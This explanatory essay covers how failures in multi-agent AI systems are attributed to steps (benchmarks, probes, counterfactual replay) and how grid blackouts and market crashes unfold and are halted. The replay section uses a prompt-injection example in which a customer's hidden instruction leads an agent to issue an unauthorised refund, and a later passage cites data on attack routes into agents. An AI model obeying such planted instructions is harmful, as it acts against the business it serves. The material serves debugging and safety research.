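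But a remedy can fail if the explanation behind it is incomplete. The joint report credits the five-second pause with stopping the fall. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Their finding is preliminary, and they do not know whether the delays drove traders away or resulted from the rush. If traders came back because they could trust the data again, a pause alone may not work next time.

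## Can a failed run of AI agents be traced to one agent or step?

*Failure attribution* means naming the agent, step or interaction responsible for a failed run. In tests published in October 2026, strong language models chose the wrong step in about half of short runs and in most long ones, although attribution should be easier for teams of AI agents than for any other system. Unlike the investigators of the Flash Crash, a developer has a full log of what the agents wrote and can often run them again.

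### The decisive error

Most studies look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. The AgentForesight monitor looks for it during the run. Researchers can test a step directly by keeping everything before it, replacing it with a correct one, and letting the team continue. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, note that the decisive error is unique by definition, since only one step can be the earliest.

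But there may be no such step, just as no single sale was decisive in the example of the three funds. If one agent looks up the wrong year, another fails to convert miles to kilometres, and either mistake alone would make the answer wrong, correcting only one still leaves the answer wrong.

Agents also act partly at random, so correcting a step changes the chance of success but doesn't always reverse the outcome. If correcting step 4 leads to success in 30% of reruns and correcting step 9 in 90%, the definition does not determine which step was decisive.

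### Comparing models with experts

Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, appeared in 2025. It has 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from teams that a program assembled and 58 from teams that people designed. Experts read each log and chose one agent and one step as the cause of the failure. The best methods at the time named the right agent in a little over half of the runs, but the right step in only about 14%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites the 14% figure as a reason not to rely on a model's reading of the log.

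In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on part of the same benchmark. The logs average 9 steps for program-assembled teams and 29 for hand-designed teams.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
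| **Claude Opus 5** | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 30% | 13% | 46% | 0% |

The percentages for long logs are consistent with a sample of only 28 runs, so the best and worst commercial models differ by four runs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not solve the problem, because the larger of the small open models were not reliably better. However, even the weakest commercial model in their table did about twice as well as the best small one, which is more encouraging.

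Identifying the agent at fault is easier than identifying the step, because one agent may take many of the steps. It is also less useful, because a developer who learns that the web-browsing agent was at fault may still have to check a dozen of its actions.

The step is hard to find partly because the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page, then made more mistakes trying to recover. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". Their method scores each step by how unusual it looks inside a language model, then uses the model's attention to estimate which earlier steps each later one relied on. A step scores higher if suspicious later steps relied on it. With a 9-billion-parameter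 model, the method found the right step in 48% of short logs and 34% of long ones. It builds the scores without labelled steps, though the researchers used some to choose its settings.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Experts are slow and can be wrong, so *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor, creates failures with a known location. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and instructs the agent to make a mistake there. It then lets the agent continue by itself and keeps the run if it fails. The dataset contains 12,326 labelled failures from 26 sets of tasks.

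TraceElephant, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), instead provides a more complete record of each run. It contains 380 runs by three agent systems, of which 220 failed. Researchers can read the full trace of each run and execute the system again. According to Zheng and colleagues, complete traces can substantially improve attribution, but the task remains difficult. Jin and colleagues tested the same methods on all three benchmarks.

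| Benchmark | Random choice | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who&When, short logs** | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| **Who&When, long logs** | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| **TraceElephant, Captain-Agent** | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| **TraceElephant, Magentic-One** | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| **Who&When Pro, text runs** | 26% | 64% | 91% |

ReCast is a classifier that Jin and colleagues trained on a language model's internal states. For Who&When Pro, they trained it on other runs from the same benchmark, which partly explains the 91%. GPT-5.6 Luna had no such training and still did at least twice as well on Who&When Pro as elsewhere, so planted errors seem easier to find. But there were also fewer steps to choose from, as the higher score for random choice shows.

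In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that some planted errors are easy to find from the wording of a single step. Checking a step properly means comparing it with others. In one run, an agent declares that a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step records that the book was not there. Xu and Gao trained a word-counting classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step, so it cannot detect such contradictions. In the two agent systems that record their reasoning, it found 100% and 95% of the planted errors. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found 59% in the first system.

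That system also has a more obvious clue. The agent writes out its reasoning up to and including the step with the planted error, and later steps contain none. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore gives the right answer in 310 of 311 runs, without reading any of the text. Xu and Gao trained four models on these labels, and all scored at least 99.7%. When they filled the empty fields with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4.

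The same weakness affects the runs that Zhang and colleagues used for AgentForesight. On its test set, a word-counting classifier that saw only the current turn tied with GPT-4.1, each finding 82 of 163 errors. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%, so a different mix of planted and natural errors would have broken the tie. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will help a developer debug real failures.

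### Several reasonable answers

Low scores on natural failures may be partly due to the benchmarks. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently judged every step of 289 logs differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a sensible way to start. A benchmark with one correct answer would count one of them as wrong, along with any model that reasoned the same way.

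In and colleagues keep every expert's judgement and rank steps by how many experts blamed them. When they sampled several answers from each language model, the answers included many of the experts' different views. They conclude that earlier low scores came from the design of the benchmarks and not from the models' lack of ability.

This goes too far. Accepting more answers as correct and allowing more attempts both make a match more likely, even by luck. Disagreement among experts also cannot explain the errors on Who&When Pro. Its builders planted the mistake themselves, and GPT-5.6 Luna still missed it in over a third of the runs. But the ranking is useful to a developer, who can start with the steps that all three experts blamed.

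### What models encode but do not report

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model that names the wrong step still contains the information needed to find the right one. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations at each step to estimate whether that step was the decisive error. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe found the right step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompting method. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

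They then tried to close the gap by *grafting*. Some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, tend to focus on the failing step. Others strongly influence which step number the model gives. Grafting takes a vote among the first group and adds the result to the second group's output. This raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on short logs from 14% to 30%.

However, the probe was trained on labelled examples, and the model answering a question was not. The probe could have learned where experts usually place the blame or how such steps are worded, much as Xu and Gao's classifier did without any language model. Grafting also uses labelled runs to choose the first group of heads. So the result shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model had already worked out the answer and failed to output it.

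Jin and colleagues found some evidence that the clues are internal. A classifier trained on the same failed runs as ReCast, but using only numerical summaries of each step's text, found 23% of the decisive errors in short logs, half as many as ReCast. But they also found that a model's raw internal states barely distinguish decisive errors from other steps until a classifier learns to combine them.

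### Naming the kind of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied what kinds of mistakes agent teams make, rather than where the mistakes occur. They read 150 logs without a fixed list of categories, named the problems they saw, and refined the names until they had 14 *failure modes*, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

| Category | Failure modes | Share of recorded failures |
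|---|---|---|
| **System design** | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 44% |
| **Misalignment between agents** | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 32% |
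| **Checking the result** | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | 24% |

Human annotators who used these definitions agreed closely, with a *kappa* of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's o1 model agreed with the humans at a kappa of 0.77, high enough for Cemri and colleagues to use a model to label 1,642 runs.

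But annotators can agree that a problem occurred without knowing whether it mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. With the model GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect checking appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, a run with this label has a 65% chance of having failed, only moderately above the 50% rate for all runs.

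Even if a label appears mostly in failed runs, the error it describes may not have caused the failures. Hard tasks could produce both more incorrect checks and more failures. The label "incorrect checking" also nearly restates the outcome, because a team that checks its work and still submits a wrong answer must have checked it incorrectly.

In an example from their own work, Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked which route most often carries attackers' instructions into an agent that then does something unsafe. In a public collection of attacks, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived in responses from online services, but 84.6% of all the tasks the two could classify used that route. After adjusting for the kind of attack, they could not show from the data that service responses were any more dangerous than local files.

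Cemri and colleagues also changed the designs of some agent teams, and performance improved by 9.4% and 15.6%. This is better evidence than the labels because it comes from an intervention. But it shows only that a design change helped on average, and doesn't identify what caused any particular run to fail.

### Rerunning a failure with one thing changed

*Counterfactual replay* means rerunning a failed run from a saved point with one thing changed, to test whether that thing contributed to the failure. Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, does this for single agents. In his example, a customer-service agent receives a message from a customer containing a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation.

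The program needs a record of everything the agent saw and did at each step, and a rule for scoring the outcome, which here is whether the agent issued a refund it should not have. It then picks a step, keeps the earlier steps as recorded, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the agent continue to the end. Since the model may choose differently each time, the program repeats this many times and records how often the bad outcome occurs.

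Suppose the agent falls for the hidden instruction 60% of the time, and always issues the refund once it has decided to. In 20 reruns from the decision, perhaps 12 end in a refund. All 20 reruns from the next step end in a refund, because the agent has already decided. Reruns from the very first step also end in a refund about 60% of the time, but only because the agent makes the decision again later. The program therefore attributes the failure to the *latest* step at which letting the agent choose again still clearly changes how often the run ends in a refund. Here that step is the decision, though someone reading the log quickly might blame the step that issued the refund.

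The method can require many reruns. If 12 of 20 reruns end in a refund, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Even that precision takes 580 partial reruns for a log of 29 steps, 20 for each step.

Having the agent choose again also reveals only mistakes that it does not always make. If the agent followed the hidden instruction every time, every rerun from every step would end in a refund and the program would find no cause. The investigator would have to change something else, and Shah's program can also force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit what the agent has read, or switch to another model. Deleting the hidden instruction and seeing the refunds stop would identify the cause, but the investigator would have to think of deleting it.

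*AgenTracer* comes closer to the usual definition of a decisive error, because it replaces an action with a correct one instead of sampling another from the same model. It used replay and planted errors to label failed runs, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Jin and colleagues report that on Who&When, this model found the right step in 37% of short logs and 21% of long ones.

### Sharing credit among steps

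Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails exactly when steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again. If we keep both recorded actions, failure is certain. If we keep one and let the agent choose the other again, the probability of failure is 0.3. If we keep neither, it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Testing one step at a time while keeping the other gives each an effect of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. These add up to 1.4, although both steps together raised the probability by only 0.91. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It adds the recorded actions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the probability of failure. If we add step 1 first, it raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3, and if we add it second, from 0.3 to 1. Its share is therefore

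½(0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455.

Step 2 has the same share, and the two add up to 0.91. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility need not add up this way. Shah tested a case with the same total that also had a third, irrelevant step. The program estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

With 29 steps there are more than 500 million sets of actions to keep or redraw, so the program samples only some of the orderings. The calculation may also keep the action that issues a refund while redrawing the step that looked up the order, which tests a situation the agent would never have reached. Shah checked the estimates only on small artificial models whose causes he had planted, so it is unclear how well they work on real failures.

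### Does the replay match the original?

All these methods assume that the rerun starts from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. They used a fixed script in place of a language model so that the agent could not introduce differences. At 24 points they saved a snapshot, restored it five times, and confirmed that the copies were identical to the snapshot. Then they let the copies and the original continue.

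The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

The copies differed from the original run because they used different random numbers. A computer usually takes random numbers in order from a long sequence fixed by a starting value, called a seed. The snapshot did not record the original run's position in this sequence, so every restored copy started again from the beginning. If the original had used 40 numbers before the snapshot, its next tool call would use the 41st, while a copy's would use the first. The copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, but not the same ones as the original. Once the researchers also restored the position, all 24 copies matched the original run.

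A developer who checked only whether the copies agreed would have trusted a faulty replay. The mismatch could then lead to a false explanation. Suppose a run failed because a search tool timed out at step 8. An investigator who suspects the plan made at step 5 restores a snapshot and rewrites the plan, and the run succeeds. If the timeout did not happen again, the old plan might have succeeded too. To check, the investigator should also rerun from the snapshot without changing anything. If that run succeeds, the rewritten plan's success is not evidence against the old plan.

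How closely the replay must match the original run depends on the question. The investigator needs the same random events to establish what would have happened in that particular run. Reruns meant to establish how often the new plan would succeed can use different random events, provided these have the same probabilities as in the original run and each rerun has its own. Reruns that share the same random events count as only one rerun.

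The differences did not affect the final result in any of the 24 cases, because the script retried each failed tool until it worked. Comparing only final results would therefore have missed them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have thus not shown that such differences lead to wrong explanations in practice, and they did not measure the effect on agents run by language models.

They note that several methods already rerun agents from an intermediate point, but that none reports how often an unchanged replay matches the original. Even Who&When Pro doesn't report this. If 10% of its replayed runs would fail without a planted error and 50% fail with one, up to a fifth of the failures would have happened anyway, and their labels would be wrong. The real rates may be much better, but they still need to be measured.

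### When the world has moved on

Replay is harder when another company hosts the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four answers they could compare matched the original. On a system they controlled, all 34 answers matched. Four is a very small sample, but Shah also reports that hosted models' answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because a server's arithmetic depends slightly on which other requests it is processing at the same time. The provider may also update or withdraw the model before anyone investigates.

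A replay can use recorded answers from tools and models only while the agent repeats its original requests. If a changed agent asks for a different web page, the log has no answer, and the live page may have changed since the failure. Some actions also can't be repeated safely, because an agent that rebooks a flight during a replay buys a second ticket. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

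Failures are harder to trace when a team's agents have different owners. Each agent may keep a private memory that no shared log contains, so an investigator who restores one agent cannot restore the others. MAST's labels also fit these teams less well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of MAST's modes, including losing the conversation history, do not arise when every agent keeps its own context. These teams also have failures that MAST does not include, such as never discovering that another agent could have done the job.

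Even a perfect replay of one agent may reveal nothing about the cause of an emergent failure. Suppose an investigator replays one Waymo car from the San Francisco blackout, using the recorded delays in the answers from remote staff. The car waits in the junction again, as its specification required. Removing that car's request shortens the queue by one, but hundreds of other cars still wait, so no single step was decisive. To find out what mattered, the investigator would have to change the confirmation rule for the whole fleet and rerun all the cars together, with the staff answering each new set of requests.

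## How much time is there to intervene?

An investigator can rerun a failure many times, but an operator has only one attempt at stopping it. She must notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and do it, and the remedy then needs time to work. Her *response time* is the sum of these four stages, counted from the first detectable sign of trouble. It has to be shorter than *T*, the time between that sign and the point of no return:

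detection + decision + action + physical effect < *T*.

A slower response allows more damage even if it comes before the deadline, because a cascade keeps growing. If the damage doubles every *d* seconds and the response takes *R* seconds, the damage will have grown to 2 to the power *R*/*d* times its original size. With *d* = 5, it will be twice as large after 5 seconds and 4,096 times as large after 60. Delay matters less when a queue grows steadily, like the one for Waymo's remote staff. After 60 seconds, its backlog is only 12 times what it was after 5.

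Every five seconds saved at any stage halves the problem, but a stage can't be shortened by more than its own length. If decision takes 45 of the 60 seconds and the other three stages take 5 each, instant detection would still leave the operator with a problem 2,048 times its original size. Halving the decision time instead would leave a problem about 181 times its original size.

Strengthening a remedy adds little time to intervene. If a problem doubles in size every *d* seconds, a remedy that can handle up to *K* times the original size must take effect within *d* log₂ *K* seconds. With *d* = 5 and *K* = 1,000, that is about 50 seconds, and doubling *K* adds only five more.

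### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member panel to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls this the first European blackout in which the voltage was too high rather than too low.

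In *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, Janusz Bialek (2026), a power engineer at Imperial College London, explains that some of the energy in a grid flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Engineers call this *reactive power*, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Heavily loaded lines absorb it, while lightly loaded ones can produce it, so the voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power. Bialek adds that reactive power cannot travel far, so operators have to control voltage locally.

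Wind and solar plants were supplying about 70% of Spain's power that day. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If one disconnected, the grid lost its absorption and the lines carried less power, both of which raised the voltage. The higher voltage could then disconnect more plants. Only ten conventional power stations were adjusting their reactive power in response to the voltage. That was fewer than usual, and few were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were.

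Trouble became obvious at 12:03, half an hour before the collapse, when power and voltage across the peninsula began to swing about 0.6 times a second. The swings lasted nearly five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, suggests that a fault in the controls of one solar plant caused them. A slower swing between Iberia and eastern Europe began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes.

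Red Eléctrica's staff followed an agreed procedure. They reconnected lines and reduced exports. The swings had also pulled the voltage down, so they switched off some *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power. These steps stopped the swings, but they left less power flowing through more lines and fewer coils absorbing reactive power, so the voltage climbed.

At 12:22, staff began switching reactors back on. They also asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start. To have it ready by 12:33, they would have had to ask by 11:03, an hour before the first large swing.

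By 12:32:00 the swings had stopped and the voltage on the main grid was below 420 kilovolts, within the Spanish limit of 435. The grid collapsed less than a minute and a half later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **12:32:00 to 12:32:57** | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW), smaller ones lose 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by 317 MW |
| **12:32:57** | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
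| **12:33:16** | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| **12:33:17 to 12:33:18** | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| **12:33:19** | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic defences begin cutting off customers |
| **12:33:21** | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| **12:33:24** | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

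The collapse came 27 seconds after the Granada trip, and the loss of generation accelerated before it. The generation lost in these trips tripled in the first 20 seconds, doubling about every 12 seconds, then nearly doubled again in little more than one second. An operator who extrapolated from the early rate would have expected that last step to take 11 seconds.

Several plants disconnected even though the voltage on the main grid was within limits. At Granada, the main grid was at about 418 kilovolts, but the voltage on the other side of the transformer was too high. Red Eléctrica infers that the device that adjusts the transformer had not caught up with the rising voltage. The company has an interest in blaming the plants, but the panel also found that protection settings at many of them did not match the requirements. Most of the disconnections between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18 are still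 unexplained.

Spain had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand and ran out of time, whereas about half of the reactors in France can connect automatically. Even a better alarm at 12:32:57 would have come too late for staff to fix the problem.

### Fast defences against a different problem

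Both countries also had automatic defences that responded within seconds. *Load shedding* cuts off customers in steps as the grid's frequency falls, because a falling frequency usually means demand exceeds generation. According to Red Eléctrica, about 2,000 MW of pumps disconnected when the frequency fell from its normal 50 cycles a second to 49.5, and another 588 MW at 49.3. Industrial and other customers followed, starting at 49. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's report, says the defences worked as designed.

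They were designed for a shortage of generation, but the main problem was excessive voltage. Cutting customers off disconnects equipment that absorbs reactive power and reduces the load on the lines, so Bialek concludes that load shedding made the overvoltage worse. Red Eléctrica agrees that it raised the voltage, and ENTSO-E's diagram of causes includes the loss of customers' reactive power absorption. But load shedding did not cause the blackout, and Bialek reports that blocking it would not have prevented the collapse.

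The defences also started late because the frequency began to fall sharply only at 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the Granada trip. By then the grid had already lost much of its generation. Equipment that responded to a rapid rise in voltage could have started sooner, and the panel recommends adding such a trigger.

A trigger that waits too long to rule out a false alarm would not have helped in Spain's overvoltage blackout. The scale that European grid operators use to classify incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. Spain's did not last that long, according to the chapter of the panel's report reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), so it was not officially a violation. The scale is meant for classifying incidents afterwards, but an alarm with the same 30-second condition would not have sounded.

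### When the clock starts

The time available depends on which event counts as the first sign. A caption in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, based on ENTSO-E's material, places all three groups of disconnections before the point of no return, which puts that point at about 12:33:18.

| First sign | Time until 12:33:18 | Slowest response that could still fit |
|---|---|---|
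| **9:00, voltage becomes more variable** | 3 hours 33 minutes | Starting a gas plant |
| **12:03, first large swing** | 30 minutes | Switching lines and reactors by hand |
| **12:32:00, voltage starts its final rise** | 78 seconds | Automatic switching |
| **12:32:57, Granada trip** | 21 seconds | Automatic switching |
| **12:33:16, Badajoz trips** | 2 seconds | Only the fastest automatic switching |

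The point of no return also depends on the available remedies. For staff who could only switch reactors by hand, it probably came before the Granada trip. Automatic switching might have delayed it until several seconds after the trip.

Red Eléctrica and Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, disagree about whether anyone should have intervened earlier. Red Eléctrica maintains that nothing at noon indicated a blackout would follow. But Aagesen said that earlier action on voltage could have kept the grid from reaching the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025).

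Luis Rouco, an engineer at Comillas, a university in Madrid, makes the most detailed case for an earlier start. In *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, Rouco (2026) used a simulation to estimate how much generation the south could lose before the voltage became uncontrollable. At 12:30 on the day of the blackout, this margin was 1,268 MW at one important substation, and the three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 MW. With five gas plants running in Andalusia, as on 30 April, the margin would have been 2,758 MW. Reversing the operators' switching of lines and reactors since noon would have raised it to 2,964 MW. The voltage had also swung by tens of kilovolts within minutes on 22 and 24 April.

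These figures suggest that the grid was already fragile before the first plant disconnected. However, two power companies, Endesa and Iberdrola, commissioned the work, and Red Eléctrica blames generating companies for much of what happened. Reversing the switching might also have brought the swings back.

Like many early warning signals, the earlier voltage swings are unreliable, since no blackout followed them on 22 or 24 April. Rouco's measure of how fast the voltage changes separates those days and 28 April from a calm day in May, but four days are too few to show how often it would give a false alarm. It might still be worth acting on, because a false alarm would only mean running extra gas plants for a few hours.

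More time does not help if operators change the system faster than they can assess it. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning that affected voltage control. Programs that check whether a grid is secure typically run every five or ten minutes. If operators switch something every minute, they can make five to ten changes before seeing an assessment of the first. EPRI notes that public reports do not identify the programs Red Eléctrica's control room had. Endesa and Iberdrola also paid for this review.

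### Two hours in Ohio

The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario also affected about 50 million people, but it took much longer to develop. A joint US-Canadian government task force found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at about 2:14 p.m. without the operators realising. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and each loss put more load on the remaining lines.

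At 4:06 another important line overloaded and disconnected, and the cascade spread beyond Ohio. The cascade was largely over by 4:13, and most of the affected area lost power in its last three minutes. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 might have prevented the wider blackout.

The operators in Ohio had almost two hours to act after the alarms failed, and one hour after the first line tripped. Either was enough time to disconnect some customers, but the operators spent nearly all of it unaware of the danger. Faster switches would have made little difference, because the delay was in detection. In Spain's last minute and a half, the slow stage was action, so faster detection alone would not have helped much.

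### Crashes in under a second

In financial markets, a failure can be over before anyone notices it. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao et al., 2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extremely fast crashes and spikes. It counted a case when a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. It found 18,520 cases, about a dozen per trading day.

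A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many situations, a person needs at least about one second to notice a signal and physically react. One of the crashes lasted 25 milliseconds, so a one-second reaction would have taken 40 times as long as the crash, even with no time spent on the decision.

Johnson and colleagues argue that markets behave differently at speeds too fast for people to take part. The sizes of crashes and spikes lasting longer than a second fitted a power law. The fit broke down with the inclusion of shorter events, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. The researchers interpret this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

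Their model explains why such a shift could make sudden moves more common. Each trader chooses among strategies based on the last *m* price movements, and there are 2^(*m*+1) strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they use a small *m*. With *m* = 3 there are 16 strategies, so 1,000 programs would average about 63 per strategy, and many would sell at the same moment. With *m* = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, enough for most traders to act differently. In the crowded case, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders rather than to its square root.

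The match with human reaction times is suggestive, but Johnson and colleagues did not know who had made the trades. They also suggest that these events were linked to the financial crisis, because the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. This is weak evidence, since bank shares were unusually volatile in those years and would have crossed a fixed threshold of 0.8% more often anyway.

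*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) re-examined the question with data on 100 heavily traded American shares in each of two later years. It found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day. Large price jumps tended to come with small trading volumes, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened just before an event. A single jump in the quoted price often accounted for much of the move.

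Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the events is a brief shortage of orders. When traders cancel waiting orders, they leave gaps, and the next purchase or sale can move the price a long way. On this account, it does not matter much whether people or programs cancelled them. Other researchers have suspected high-frequency traders, whose programs react fastest, of causing the events or making them worse.

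These explanations are compatible. If fast programs supply most of the waiting orders and withdraw them together, they cause the shortage. Henrichs and colleagues could not test this because they lacked full records of waiting orders, and they did not rule out other mechanisms. Knowing the cause would help a regulator decide whose behaviour to change, but a person could not intervene during a 25-millisecond crash, whatever the cause.

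### Collapse in seconds, explanation in months

Operators cannot wait for an agreed explanation either. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the Granada trip. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists 16 meetings of the expert panel between 12 May 2025 and 16 March 2026. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026, 326 days after the blackout.

The delay came partly from difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies. The panel also had to untangle many interacting factors, including the swings, weak voltage control, slow manual switching and badly set protection. According to Power Magazine, none of them would have caused the collapse alone. This explanation did not settle who was responsible. In April 2026, Spain's energy regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large power companies,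 and Bialek wrote in August that the results were not yet known.

| Failure | Build-up | Fast phase | Human response | Time to an accepted explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North American blackout, 2003** | Almost 2 hours after the alarms failed | 7 minutes | Operators did not recognise the danger in time | About 8 months |
| **Flash Crash, 2010** | About 10 minutes after the large sale began | About 4½ minutes | An automatic pause came first | Official report in under 5 months, still disputed |
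| **Iberian blackout, 2025** | 30 minutes from the first large swing, or 3½ hours from the first unusual voltages | 27 seconds | Staff stopped the swings but could not switch reactors in time | Almost 11 months, with responsibility still unsettled |
| **San Francisco robotaxis, 2025** | About 5 hours after signals went dark | About 1 hour | Waymo suspended service after 55 minutes | About 6 weeks for the main mechanism |
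| **Ultrafast market events** | A brief shortage of orders | Under 1.5 seconds, sometimes 25 milliseconds | Usually impossible | Still disputed after more than a decade |

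## Can automatic safeguards stop a cascade without making it worse?

When a cascade takes seconds, only an automatic safeguard can act in time. But Spain's automatic load shedding worked as designed and pushed up a voltage that was already too high. A *circuit breaker* is a rule, fixed in advance, that automatically halts or limits activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Its designers have to choose what to measure, where to set the threshold, what to halt and how to resume, and a bad choice can make the breaker contribute to the cascade.

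### Halting a stock market

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after share prices fell more than 20% in one day in 1987. Under the current rules, a computer checks the S&P 500 index every second against the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. After a 15-minute halt, each share reopens with an auction on its main exchange. The auction matches waiting orders at a single price, so that the first trade does not depend on which order arrives first.

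The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Time the index reached −7% | Change over the whole day |
|---|---|---|
| **9 March** | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| **12 March** | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| **16 March** | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| **18 March** | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the breaker had worked as intended. All S&P 500 shares resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices were then less volatile. The exchanges wrote this report about their own rules, with advice from large trading firms. On three of the four days with halts, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. This does not count against the breaker, because a halt is meant to interrupt panic and cannot prevent a fall caused by bad news.

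The halts did not reach every market at once. CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff listened to a conference call and halted trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in these gaps, far fewer than the 27,000 that fast traders exchanged in 14 seconds during the Flash Crash. But in a faster fall, sellers could have used the minute to move from the halted market to the open one. CME has since changed its rules so that its main share-index futures reopen five minutes before shares do, giving share traders a recent price to go by.

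### A pause of five seconds

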